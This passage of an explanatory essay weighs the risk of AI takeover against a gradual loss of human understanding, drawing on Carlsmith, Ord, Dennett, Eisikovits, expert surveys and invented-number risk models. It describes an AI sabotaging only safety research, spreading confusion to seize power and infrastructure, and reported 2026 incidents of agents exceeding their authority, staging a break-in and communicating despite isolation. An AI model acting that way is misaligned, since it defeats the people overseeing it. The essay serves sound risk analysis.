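| **Need for misaligned goals** | None | The targets differ from what people want | The systems' goals conflict with people's |
| **Reversibility** | Usually reversible, if people have time and nobody stops them | Harder as dependence grows | People can stop early attempts, but not a completed takeover |
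| **Present evidence** | Measured short-term losses of skill and public exchange; no permanent loss | Many cases of gaming a measure; none across a whole society | Unauthorised and coordinated actions by agents; no lasting seizure of power |

There is better evidence for a loss of sense-making than for a takeover, but only for the early stages of that loss. For example, experiments can detect a decline in a doctor's skill within months. Nobody could report a completed takeover afterwards, so the lack of a past example is only weak evidence about the chance of a future one.

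### How each risk affects the other

Weak human understanding makes a takeover easier at several stages. Developers who can't explain a system are less likely to find its unintended goals before releasing it. Officials who can't follow what it does may miss an early attempt to gain power. Carlsmith also notes that AI could take control of automated factories and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers, so a society that can no longer run them by hand has lost a safeguard.

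His premises allow a rough estimate of how much this might matter. Suppose that weaker understanding raised the chance of a trillion-dollar failure from 65 to 75 per cent, and the chance that people then failed to contain it from 40 to 60 per cent. With his other 2021 numbers unchanged, his overall risk estimate would rise from about 5 to 9 per cent. The two increases are invented, but the example shows that a loss of sense-making could be a large risk factor for takeover.

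A takeover attempt could also damage human understanding. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might gain power includes spreading confusion and mistrust so that institutions respond badly. A lasting decline in sense-making could then result from the attempt rather than cause it.

However, a fast takeover needs no earlier decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the "capability-control gap" as

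G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The paper warns that neither quantity has an agreed unit and that a growing gap does not prove that control has failed. As a picture, though, it separates two problems. The gap can widen because people's abilities decline, or because AI improves while people's abilities stay the same or even increase.

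Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the second case, in which AI helps build much more powerful versions of itself before people can understand them. Even a society with excellent schools, honest newspapers and skilled engineers could lose control this way. This would not require any loss of understanding, because nobody would ever have understood the new systems.

Good understanding does not guarantee a good response either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). They believe that no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, they have noticed and explained the danger, but competition keeps them from acting on it.

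Weak human understanding does not by itself lead to takeover either. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, a society could forget how everything worked without any machine trying to rule it. The society would still be vulnerable to gradual disempowerment, or to whoever controlled the machines.

### When the remedies conflict

Using AI to supervise and study other AI could reduce the risk of takeover. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI helps developers build more capable AI, and another in which it helps them make AI safe, for example by running alignment research, finding security holes or watching for agents that break their rules. If AI speeds up only the first loop, human safety researchers will probably fall behind. He therefore hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not to overpower humanity. Developers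 would try to make this period last as long as they could.

This remedy could worsen the loss of human sense-making. Safety researchers who let AI design experiments and interpret the results may lose the practice they need to judge the work, as junior engineers seem to when an assistant writes their code. Carlsmith acknowledged in 2025 that people would increasingly struggle to evaluate what these systems produce, and that the systems might be working against them. A hostile AI could do excellent work on most tasks and sabotage only safety research. Christiano's point about automated checkers also applies here. The subtitle of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* includes both the claim that "we have a real shot" and a warning that there are many ways to fail.

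AI supervision doesn't have to leave people more ignorant. Developers could favour tools whose findings an engineer can test for herself, as with Claude's diagnosis of the crashing jobs, and regularly give human researchers some problems to solve unaided. This would slow the work, which developers will find hard to accept in a race.

Slower deployment might reduce both risks. In the undated talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each one. Slower deployment would also give people more time to train their successors and discover which skills they need to keep. But a pause in building more capable models would not achieve all of this, because doctors and programmers could keep losing skills by relying on existing models. Protecting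 those skills requires limits on how people use today's AI, or regular practice without it.

Rival countries may refuse to slow down. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that their situation may be more hopeful than it looks. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, its rival would face 60 per cent, and going slowly together would cut the chance to 10 per cent. To compare the outcomes, suppose that the country values a surviving world under its own leadership at 100, one under its rival's at 40, and a shared one at 70. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for the country are then:

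| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 63 | 16 |
| **Country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The country does best by copying its rival. If the rival is going slowly, rushing lowers the expected value from 63 to 50, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by rushing no matter what the other did.

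The result depends on both countries believing the danger is real. A government that thinks extinction is impossible will value rushing at 100 and rush regardless. Countries therefore need some shared understanding of the risk before they can agree to slow down, and a public that cannot tell good evidence from bad will find it harder to reach that understanding.

Carlsmith worries that an international body strong enough to enforce restraint could concentrate power dangerously, and that democracies might slow down while authoritarian governments did not. He still supports building the means to slow down, but he also wants serious work on automated safety research because he doubts that a long global pause is achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares favor a pause because they doubt that anyone can trust automated safety research.

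## How writers rank the two risks and why

How writers rank the two risks affects what they recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI development because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. A halt would help much less if the main danger is that people will forget how to think, since they can become dependent on the AI they already have. Writers also often rank the risks by different criteria, such as which is more likely, which would be worse, or which deserves more work now. A few who seem to rank the loss of understanding above machine takeover are comparing it with something else.

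### Human thought first

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", a line quoted in The Dish's *I vs AI* (2015). He compared the idea that AI will outgrow its creators and rule them to an urban legend, with a certain scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. He thought such alarms distracted people from a much closer disaster that needed no further breakthroughs. After centuries of learning to understand nature, he argued, people were about to hand control to machines that cannot think. Each step towards this makes sense by itself, because it would be foolish to do a huge calculation by hand when a machine can do it. Dennett did not mind people handing over drudgery, provided they remembered how little the machines understood and kept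 their own skills in use.

Dennett worried that machines would make clueless decisions and that people who relied on them would lose their own abilities. Better AI reduces the first danger, because more capable machines make fewer such decisions, but it increases the second, because people have even less reason to practise a skill when a machine is excellent at it.

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits made the best-known case for ranking the loss of human sense-making above machine takeover in a 2023 essay, which Scientific American republished as *AI Is an Existential Threat*. He called fears of an AI catastrophe "overblown and misdirected". He thought AI was nowhere near able to do as much damage as COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people, or the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, which probably killed more than 200,000. He considered the danger "existential in the philosophical rather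 than apocalyptic sense". He argued that as algorithms decide whom to hire and who gets a loan, people get worse at making such judgements themselves. Recommendation engines also leave less room for happy accidents, and if chatbots end the college essay, teachers will lose one of their main ways of teaching students to think.

His case against takeover has dated faster than his case about judgement. He argued that AI applications carried out specific tasks and were far from being able to plan several steps towards a goal, or to reach important infrastructure on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents planned and carried out a break-in at another company. That is still far from a takeover, but sceptics now need a different argument.

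Sasha Mudd, in Prospect's *Will AI rob us of our humanity?* (2024), asked whether people should want to live in an automated world even if it arrived without harm or disruption. She thought not, because people value learning for more than the answers it produces. People who work through hard problems also learn to tolerate frustration, examine their prejudices and argue with those who disagree. Mudd's "gravest dystopian scenario" is "a society that lacks the virtues only human learning can impart", rather than rogue AI or mass unemployment.

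Acemoglu, whose models of knowledge collapse and AI aggregation appear above, has also compared the two risks directly. MIT News quotes him as saying that the risk is "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines will someday rule over people. He was more concerned that AI would undermine people's ability to learn, experiment, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do. In Inquirer's *Will we squander the AI opportunity?*, he also warned of job losses, inequality and the power of a few companies, and wrote that AI "may even destroy democracy and human civilization as we know it". The phrase "as we know it" leaves open whether people could build another civilisation afterwards.

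In *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (April 2026), Dani Rodrik called the displacement of human thought "an even greater risk" than the loss of jobs. People sometimes read him as comparing it with takeover, which he did not discuss. His own work shows how the displacement might happen. AI can now do in under half an hour what would take a research assistant several days, and Rodrik still chooses the research questions himself. However, the AI has begun to suggest further questions, and he can imagine being tempted to let it choose. He called the complete disappearance of general knowledge "only a theoretical possibility for now".

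Evan Liu's student essay, *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (2026), ranks the two risks in its title and says little more about rogue machines. It explains why young people might stop learning. Spending three years on tax law or organic chemistry is a bet that the future will reward the effort. Many young Americans already doubted that it would, for reasons such as house prices and debt. A survey Liu cites found that almost a third of Generation Z are risking money on sports betting, prediction markets or cryptocurrency. AI gives them a reason to think that investing in themselves is a losing bet too. In the terms of the knowledge-collapse model, the reward for learning falls, and it may fall furthest for people with the most years of learning ahead of them.

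### Takeover first

Ord gave the most explicit ranking by putting a number on each risk. In *The Precipice* (2020) he estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
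| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord put the total for all risks at about 1 in 6. His list has no row for a loss of understanding, which would have to fall under one of the two miscellaneous rows or count as a risk factor that makes the others worse. So he ranked AI above every other risk he listed without comparing it directly with a decline in human thought. He also warned that any figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which is enough to change the order of the first four rows.

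Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a detailed comparison to rank machine takeover as the greater risk. Their book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls "unequivocal". If building superintelligence means that everyone dies, then the loss of human skills such as arithmetic cannot matter as much.

In a post quoted by Axios, Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote of AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

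A contributor to a 2026 study of how societies could become more resilient to AI objects to the study's questions because they are based on the assumption that people will still be around. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026), the contributor expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless something changes, and considers other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

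### One process, or a false contrast

Kulveit and colleagues do not say which danger is greater. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence without a sudden grab for power, so a writer who looks only for a coup may miss this danger. An online essay about their paper, *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment*, describes people "eroded by a slow and steady relinquishment of influence" rather than overthrown. Kasirzadeh likewise presents her accumulative hypothesis as an addition to the decisive one, and hopes it will reconcile people who worry about today's harms with people who worry about extinction.

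In an interview with Markowitz, *Why the AI “megasystem problem” needs our attention*, the philosopher Susan Schneider says she considers losing control of a network of AI systems, or "megasystem", to be "far more plausible than a single AI going rogue". She describes today's systems as savants, brilliant at some things and very bad at others, and expects superintelligence to emerge when many of them link up, train one another and collude in ways nobody anticipated. She thinks a megasystem would also be harder to monitor because no single system is responsible.

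This claim is about the form a takeover would take, and Schneider discusses the loss of understanding separately. She says chatbots learn users' personalities and nudge them towards ideas they mistake for their own, and that the variety of opinion collapses when millions of people use them. She thinks both problems will escalate without independent critics, but does not say that either causes the other. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to her claim about takeover, since agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. But those agents were all part of one company's test, and her claim concerns systems from many companies.

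*AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, an essay in Social Europe, rejects the contrast between AI's benefits and its harms. It argues that when an AI does a task better than a person would have, the same event gives the person a better result and deprives them of practice. The essay adds that a court or a regulator consists of human judgement accumulated over time. If that is right, an institution could lose its judgement while its offices and rules stayed the same.

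The two risks overlap, and each can make the other more likely. But they are not a single process, because they can need opposite remedies. For example, safety researchers might hand their checking to AI to guard against takeover and lose practice as a result.

### Neither

Few writers deny both dangers in the same work. The best sceptics usually take them one at a time.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide the most thorough review of writing on takeover. For *AI going rogue?*, they searched two large databases of academic journals and narrowed 233 entries to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk by removing duplicates and irrelevant work. They found bold claims with little support, such as speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. Many papers defined dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness, which nobody knows how to observe in a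 machine. Few considered the power stations, companies and laws that any real AI depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil recommend studying those conditions instead of the worst imaginable outcome.

The criticism is valid for the papers it describes, but it does not address the better versions of the argument. Carlsmith's version requires machines to plan and have goals, but not to be conscious. The reviewers also searched in September 2024 and left out books and reports, although they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place there.

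El Louadi comes closest to being a sceptic about both risks. He doubts takeover in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), and he co-wrote the critique of the knowledge-collapse model. He describes Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates both. *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people slow down and keep control, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict what would happen if somebody built superintelligence but don't commit to a date. El Louadi also wrote before the incidents of 2026.

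The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was not persuaded by the earlier writers. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators.

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that people who hand mental work to AI can lose skills or fail to acquire them. But they think the risk depends on how people use AI, and that basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient than particular skills. A radiologist could lose her skill at spotting tumours while her memory and attention stayed as good as ever. She could then relearn the skill, so the loss would not be permanent.

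By Bostrom's definition, Eisikovits is also one of the sceptics. He calls the takeover scenarios science fiction, and he writes that people are losing skills but that the human species "will survive such losses".

### Vinanzi and Miotti

In autumn 2026 the *Daily Mail* quoted a supporter of each ranking in the same report, and news sites in several countries retold it. Ukraine's TSN published the fullest retelling, *ШІ може знищити людство не так, як у «Термінаторі»*. The two men's positions bear closely on each other, though neither man was replying to the other.

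Samuele Vinanzi, who teaches robotics and AI at Sheffield Hallam University, fears *enfeeblement*, the slow erosion of human abilities as people hand tasks to machines. Many small decisions could eventually leave people struggling to think without AI and less able to understand, check or overrule the systems they depend on. In his example, American forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese-flagged ship because of a chatbot's false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They avoided a disaster only because somebody stopped to ask questions.

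TSN reports that he sees enfeeblement as the real threat from AI, while Новини.LIVE's *Не роботи й не ядерна зброя* says he calls it one of the main risks. Both retellings say he doubts the dramatic scenarios because anything an AI does in the physical world still depends on people, materials and infrastructure. For example, somebody has to do the laboratory work to make a deadly virus, and the most sensitive systems in nuclear power stations often have no connection to the internet.

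Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks a superintelligent AI could gather unprecedented power because people will have built AI so deeply into the economy, infrastructure and armed forces. People would be collateral damage as it sought more resources, as ants are when somebody builds a motorway, even if it were not malicious. He also thinks this might not happen gradually. Miotti had made a similar case in a *Spectator* column in May, available on QOSHE as *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), which calls AI the most consequential technology since the splitting of the atom.

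Vinanzi and Miotti disagree largely about how much of the world still depends on human physical work, and when that will change. Vinanzi's objection is strong today, but the enfeeblement he fears would gradually remove the obstacle he relies on. A society that had handed its hospitals, power grid and army to machines would also have handed over the people, materials and infrastructure an AI would need for a takeover. Even before then, an AI might hire or deceive people to do physical work for it. So someone who finds Vinanzi's enfeeblement likely has a reason to take Miotti's takeover more seriously, at least in the longer run.

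### Two senses of "existential"

Eisikovits openly changes the meaning of "existential" from Bostrom's sense, which concerns whether humanity survives with its potential intact. He uses an older philosophical sense, from writers such as Søren Kierkegaard and Jean-Paul Sartre, which concerns what it is like to be a person who has to choose how to live. A risk can be existential in this older sense without threatening anyone's survival.

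Other writers shift from one sense of "existential" to the other. The futurist Roger Spitz (2026), in an essay for the same study as the contributor who put extinction first, draws on Sartre's slogan "existence precedes essence", meaning that people make themselves what they are through their choices. Spitz reasons that people lose some of that freedom if algorithms make the choices. He then quotes Bostrom's definition and states that the curtailing of human agency and choice "is a concrete existential risk". Under that definition, the loss would have to be both drastic and permanent, which Spitz does not argue. He suggests that the real danger may be that "human beings start thinking and responding like idle machines", which he calls superstupidity.

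If everybody stopped making their own judgements for sixty years and then started again, Bostrom would call the loss endurable. For people who spent their whole adult lives that way, the loss would be complete, and their grandchildren's recovery would be no comfort. Both descriptions are right, but a writer who shows only that people are likely to suffer such a lifelong loss has not shown that it outranks extinction by Bostrom's measure, which considers whether humanity recovers.

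Eisikovits ends with T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". Bostrom took his category of "whimpers" from the same poem. Bostrom's whimpers are irrevocable, but Eisikovits describes diminished people without saying whether they could recover. Their loss would be a whimper in Bostrom's sense only if it is permanent and if choosing for oneself is a large part of what makes the human future worth having, as Krook believes.

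### Evidence that already exists

Writers who rank the decline of human thought first can cite measurements of it, while no comparable data exist for a machine takeover. Researchers have found that Polish endoscopists detected fewer adenomas, programmers scored lower on quizzes, and Stack Overflow users posted fewer questions.

The data are good evidence that something is happening, but weak evidence about whether it will last. People's unaided skills will fall in the first few years whether society is heading for a permanent loss or will adapt to AI as it adapted to calculators, so an early decline can't help anyone decide between the two. More useful evidence would be a skill that did not return after people had practised without AI for a year, or a hospital that tried to rebuild a lost specialism and failed.

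Takeover, like the loss of human sense-making, has early signs that people can study, including agents that exceeded their authority and coordinated an attack. In both cases, the signs leave open whether the problem will lead to an existential catastrophe. The evidence supports spending money on the loss of sense-making, since some harm has probably begun, but it doesn't show that this is the larger existential risk.

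### No recovery from extinction

Writers who rank machine takeover as the greater risk point out that people can learn from any disaster except one that kills them all. This is the best reason for giving extinction special weight, and it applies equally to a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless.

Other efforts at resilience still matter even if AI could cause extinction. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that people will go on living in a society with good or bad schools, courts and newspapers. Severity alone also can't settle how risks are ranked. Asteroids could cause extinction too, but people don't ignore AI until they have dealt with asteroids, because an asteroid is so unlikely to cause extinction this century.

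Building resilience may also reduce the risk of extinction. A power grid that people can run by hand is useful in an ordinary blackout and harder for a hostile AI to seize.

### Understanding as a defence against other risks

A society needs sense-making to deal with pandemics, wars, climate change and AI itself. On this argument, losing it is the worst loss because it makes every other danger worse.

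A risk factor can matter as much as the largest single risk, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a loss of understanding would raise the risk of a takeover from 5 to 9 per cent, as in the example based on Carlsmith's premises, and the risk of existential catastrophe from all other causes from 5 to 10 per cent. Preventing the loss would then remove about 9 percentage points of risk, as much as eliminating takeover would remove in a world where the loss had already happened.

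But four of those points are takeover risk, so a writer who lists 9 points under takeover and another 9 under lost understanding counts those four twice and exaggerates the total. The argument also holds only to the extent that better understanding leads to better decisions. According to Coxon, it has not done so at Anthropic, but it might help voters and governments, who could change the rules of the race.

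### The charge of speculation

Dennett, who calls takeover an urban legend, Ball, who calls it a fantasy, and Bareis and colleagues, in their review, all complain that nobody can test the argument for it. The reviewers point out that analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability, which is very hard when nobody can prove or disprove the forecast. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have, compared with the actual agonies of the present.

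This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of takeover, but not to assume that the true figure is low. Nobody had seen a nuclear war in 1950 either, and governments were right not to wait for data. When people don't know whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, they should plan for both.

Doctors have been observed losing skills, but the claim that humanity will permanently lose its ability to understand its own systems is a forecast that depends on a long chain of events nobody has seen. Writers who reject takeover as speculative should reject this forecast for the same reason, which would leave a serious but recoverable problem.

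Ball's objection to industry insiders has some force. Companies can benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to end the world, and engineers who spend their days on AI may overrate it. But insiders also see models before they are released, and some, like Coxon, have resigned over what they believe. Philosophers have interests too, and might be expected to rank the loss of thought highly, so it is usually safer to examine the arguments than the people making them.

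### Neglect and ease of prevention

Dennett thought that alarms about takeover drew attention away from the more pressing problem, the loss of human sense-making, and Eisikovits wrote much the same. If they are right, a little extra work on human skill could achieve a lot.

Writers who say takeover gets more attention may be right about headlines, especially since September 2026, but headlines are a poor measure of how much work is being done on each risk. Millions of teachers, examiners and professional bodies already work to keep people competent, though few have had long to think about AI. Far fewer people work on preventing a takeover. The two risks do not always compete for attention, since some measures, such as a rule that a named official must be able to explain and reverse an AI's decision, would help with both.

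It is also unclear which risk is easier to prevent. Rodrik suggests that researchers disclose how they used AI, and that publication and promotion decisions give most weight to the products of the human mind. A university could adopt these measures next year, but a disclosure rule would not help Evan Liu's student, who wonders why she should learn to write at all. If the same help that improves people's work also erodes their skills, as Social Europe argues, then people can keep a skill only by sometimes refusing help that would have given them a better result. Millions of people would have to do this repeatedly. A takeover might be easier to prevent because only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, but those companies and their governments have very strong reasons not to stop.

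### A comparison with invented numbers

The usual formula for risk can be extended to separate the chance that a harm occurs from the chance that it lasts:

expected loss = chance it happens × chance it is permanent × share of the future's value lost

Every number in this table is invented:

| | Happens | Permanent | Value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
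| Decline that people usually reverse | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Decline that lasts more often | 40% | 30% | 50% | 0.06 |

In the first case, takeover is two and a half times as bad as the decline. If the chance that the decline is permanent rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the decline becomes the greater risk. The two risks are equal at 25 per cent, because 0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.25.

Changing either of the other two numbers for the decline would not have reversed the ranking. With permanence at 10 per cent, a decline that was certain to happen would only tie with takeover (1 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05), and one that destroyed all value would still score lower (0.40 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.04). The ranking here therefore depends on permanence, the number for which writers on the decline of thought offer the least evidence.

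The answer also depends on how likely a takeover is. If the decline keeps its 40 per cent chance and its 50 per cent loss of value, it becomes the greater risk only when its chance of being permanent exceeds the figure on the right:

| Chance of takeover | Permanence needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |

Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 would rank the loss of human sense-making first only if they thought a decline had at least an even chance of being permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares think takeover is more likely than any estimate in the table, so they would rank it first whatever they believed about human skill. Ball is presumably near the top of the table, where even a small chance of permanent decline is enough to rank the loss of sense-making first.

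The formula ignores any decline that people eventually reverse. That makes sense for someone who thinks humanity could have millions of years ahead, since one bad century would be a tiny part of the whole. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their children has much less reason to ignore such a decline. For her, a decline that lasts a century is as bad as a permanent one, so she would leave permanence out of the calculation. The decline then scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, four times the score for takeover. This may explain why Eisikovits and Mudd can rank the loss of thought first without asking whether it would last.

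The smaller risk is sometimes the better one to work on first. In the first case, the decline scores 0.02 and takeover 0.05. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Training in unaided skills would cut the chance of a decline from 40 to 30 per cent, lowering the expected loss by 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005. Research on controlling AI would cut the chance of takeover from 5 to 4.8 per cent, lowering the expected loss by 0.002, so the government should pay for the training. If the research could instead cut the chance of takeover to 4 per cent, it would lower the expected loss by 0.01 and be the better choice. To set priorities, a government therefore needs to know how much each programme would reduce the expected loss, and neither Dennett and Eisikovits nor Yudkowsky and Soares offer figures for that.

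## What surveys, forecasts and risk lists show about the ranking

The probabilities in the tables above are invented. Estimates from surveys of people who study AI could replace some of them, but none of the surveys described here included a question comparing a permanent loss of sense-making with a machine takeover. Their questions covered related outcomes, over different periods and on different scales.

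### Scenarios for an existential catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What happens | Closest risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Takeover |
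| *What failure looks like*, part two | Many systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Takeover |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | Systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence | Between the two |
| War | AI makes a war between people catastrophic | Neither |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to do the damage | Neither |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of these scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". Part one, the scenario closest to a loss of sense-making, was therefore roughly level with each of the takeover scenarios.

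But the list contains two kinds of takeover. The mean answer for each scenario was between 15 and 18 per cent. Means, unlike medians, can be added, so the two takeover scenarios together got 30 to 36 per cent, about twice as much as part one. The instructions also favoured takeover, because respondents had to exclude from part one any case in which a takeover scenario also happened, including a slow loss of influence that ended in a takeover.

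The similar medians also hide a lot of disagreement. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Few were sure of their answers, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

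These percentages assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't show how likely one is. If someone gives part one 12.5 per cent and thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, their overall probability for part one is 1.25 per cent. If they think the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, it is about 0.1 per cent.

The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years, and 69 per cent of respondents had already lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Part one is only partly about sense-making, because the people in it may reason as well as ever. A society that forgot how its systems worked while AI still did what people wanted would belong under "other", if anywhere.

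### Extinction estimates and levels of concern

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of advanced AI leading to human extinction or something similar. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

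The survey's main question covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected machines to kill everyone and one who expected people to gradually become helpless could both answer 10 per cent, so the result can't be used to rank the two risks.

The researchers also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. In six cases, more than half thought the scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, had the highest share, at 86 per cent, and every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of respondents. Respondents could express extreme concern about as many scenarios as they liked, and someone can be very concerned both about a harm she considers nearly certain and about a far worse one she puts at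 5 per cent. The ratings therefore don't show that researchers think false information is worse than extinction. None of the eleven scenarios was a loss of skill or understanding as such.

Critics have suggested that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. AI Impacts contrasts this with the 4 per cent response rate of a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, although it is comparing its own survey with a rival's.

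AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 and described the researchers' view in the subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in 2024, so even these results predate the break-in at Hugging Face and most of the experiments on lost skill.

The World Economic Forum asks a wider range of experts, from business and government as well as universities, to rate the severity of global risks. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years, while "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked thirtieth. Over ten years, they ranked fourth and fifth. Neither category matches the risks compared here, since adverse outcomes of AI could include lost jobs as well as a takeover, and a risk can be severe over ten years without being existential.

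### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the danger.

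No single category in the study covers the loss of sense-making. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the results, lists the definitions that the experts saw. The closest category is "Loss of human agency and autonomy", because it includes people who delegate key decisions to AI and become "cognitively enfeebled". "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers emotional and practical dependence. Unreliable information falls under several categories, including false information and "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world.

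Takeover belongs mainly under AI misalignment. The experts gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, and 9 per cent with pragmatic efforts. With those efforts, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance, and only five risks more than 10 per cent. Loss of human agency was not among those five, so the experts put it between 5 and 10 per cent, close to misalignment.

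The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than for "existential", so this near tie may not hold for existential risk. A risk could qualify as catastrophic by killing more than a million people, by causing more than $100 billion of damage (less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year), or by doing comparable harm to something like democracy. The experts might have given misalignment 9 per cent because they feared a takeover, or because they expected a malfunctioning system to cause very expensive damage.

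The scale probably also understates the loss of sense-making. Saeri and colleagues measured harm in ten areas, including deaths, money, infrastructure, rights and privacy, but none covered skill or understanding. An expert could count a lost ability only through the damage it later caused, and five years is a short time for that damage to appear. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

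This may help to explain why overreliance ranked only 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them. Another possible reason is that each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, but could name any risk as a top concern. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks, and those who rated misalignment had chosen it as a field they knew, perhaps because it worried them.

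### Two kinds of forecast

Experts on a risk are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Saeri and colleagues also compare their Delphi results with tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, far below any estimate in the Delphi study. The higher threshold accounts for some of the difference. The choice of participants may account for more, because subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction.

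Forecasts of a loss of sense-making are harder to find. The blog post *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* gives a 70 per cent chance of a systemic breakdown in how humanity decides what is true, if there is an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI would compress something like a century of progress into a decade or less. People would see one basic belief after another overturned and have no time to find out which AI systems deserved their trust. On this estimate, a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion would imply a 14 per cent chance of a breakdown (0.20 × 0.70), plus the chance of a breakdown happening without an explosion.

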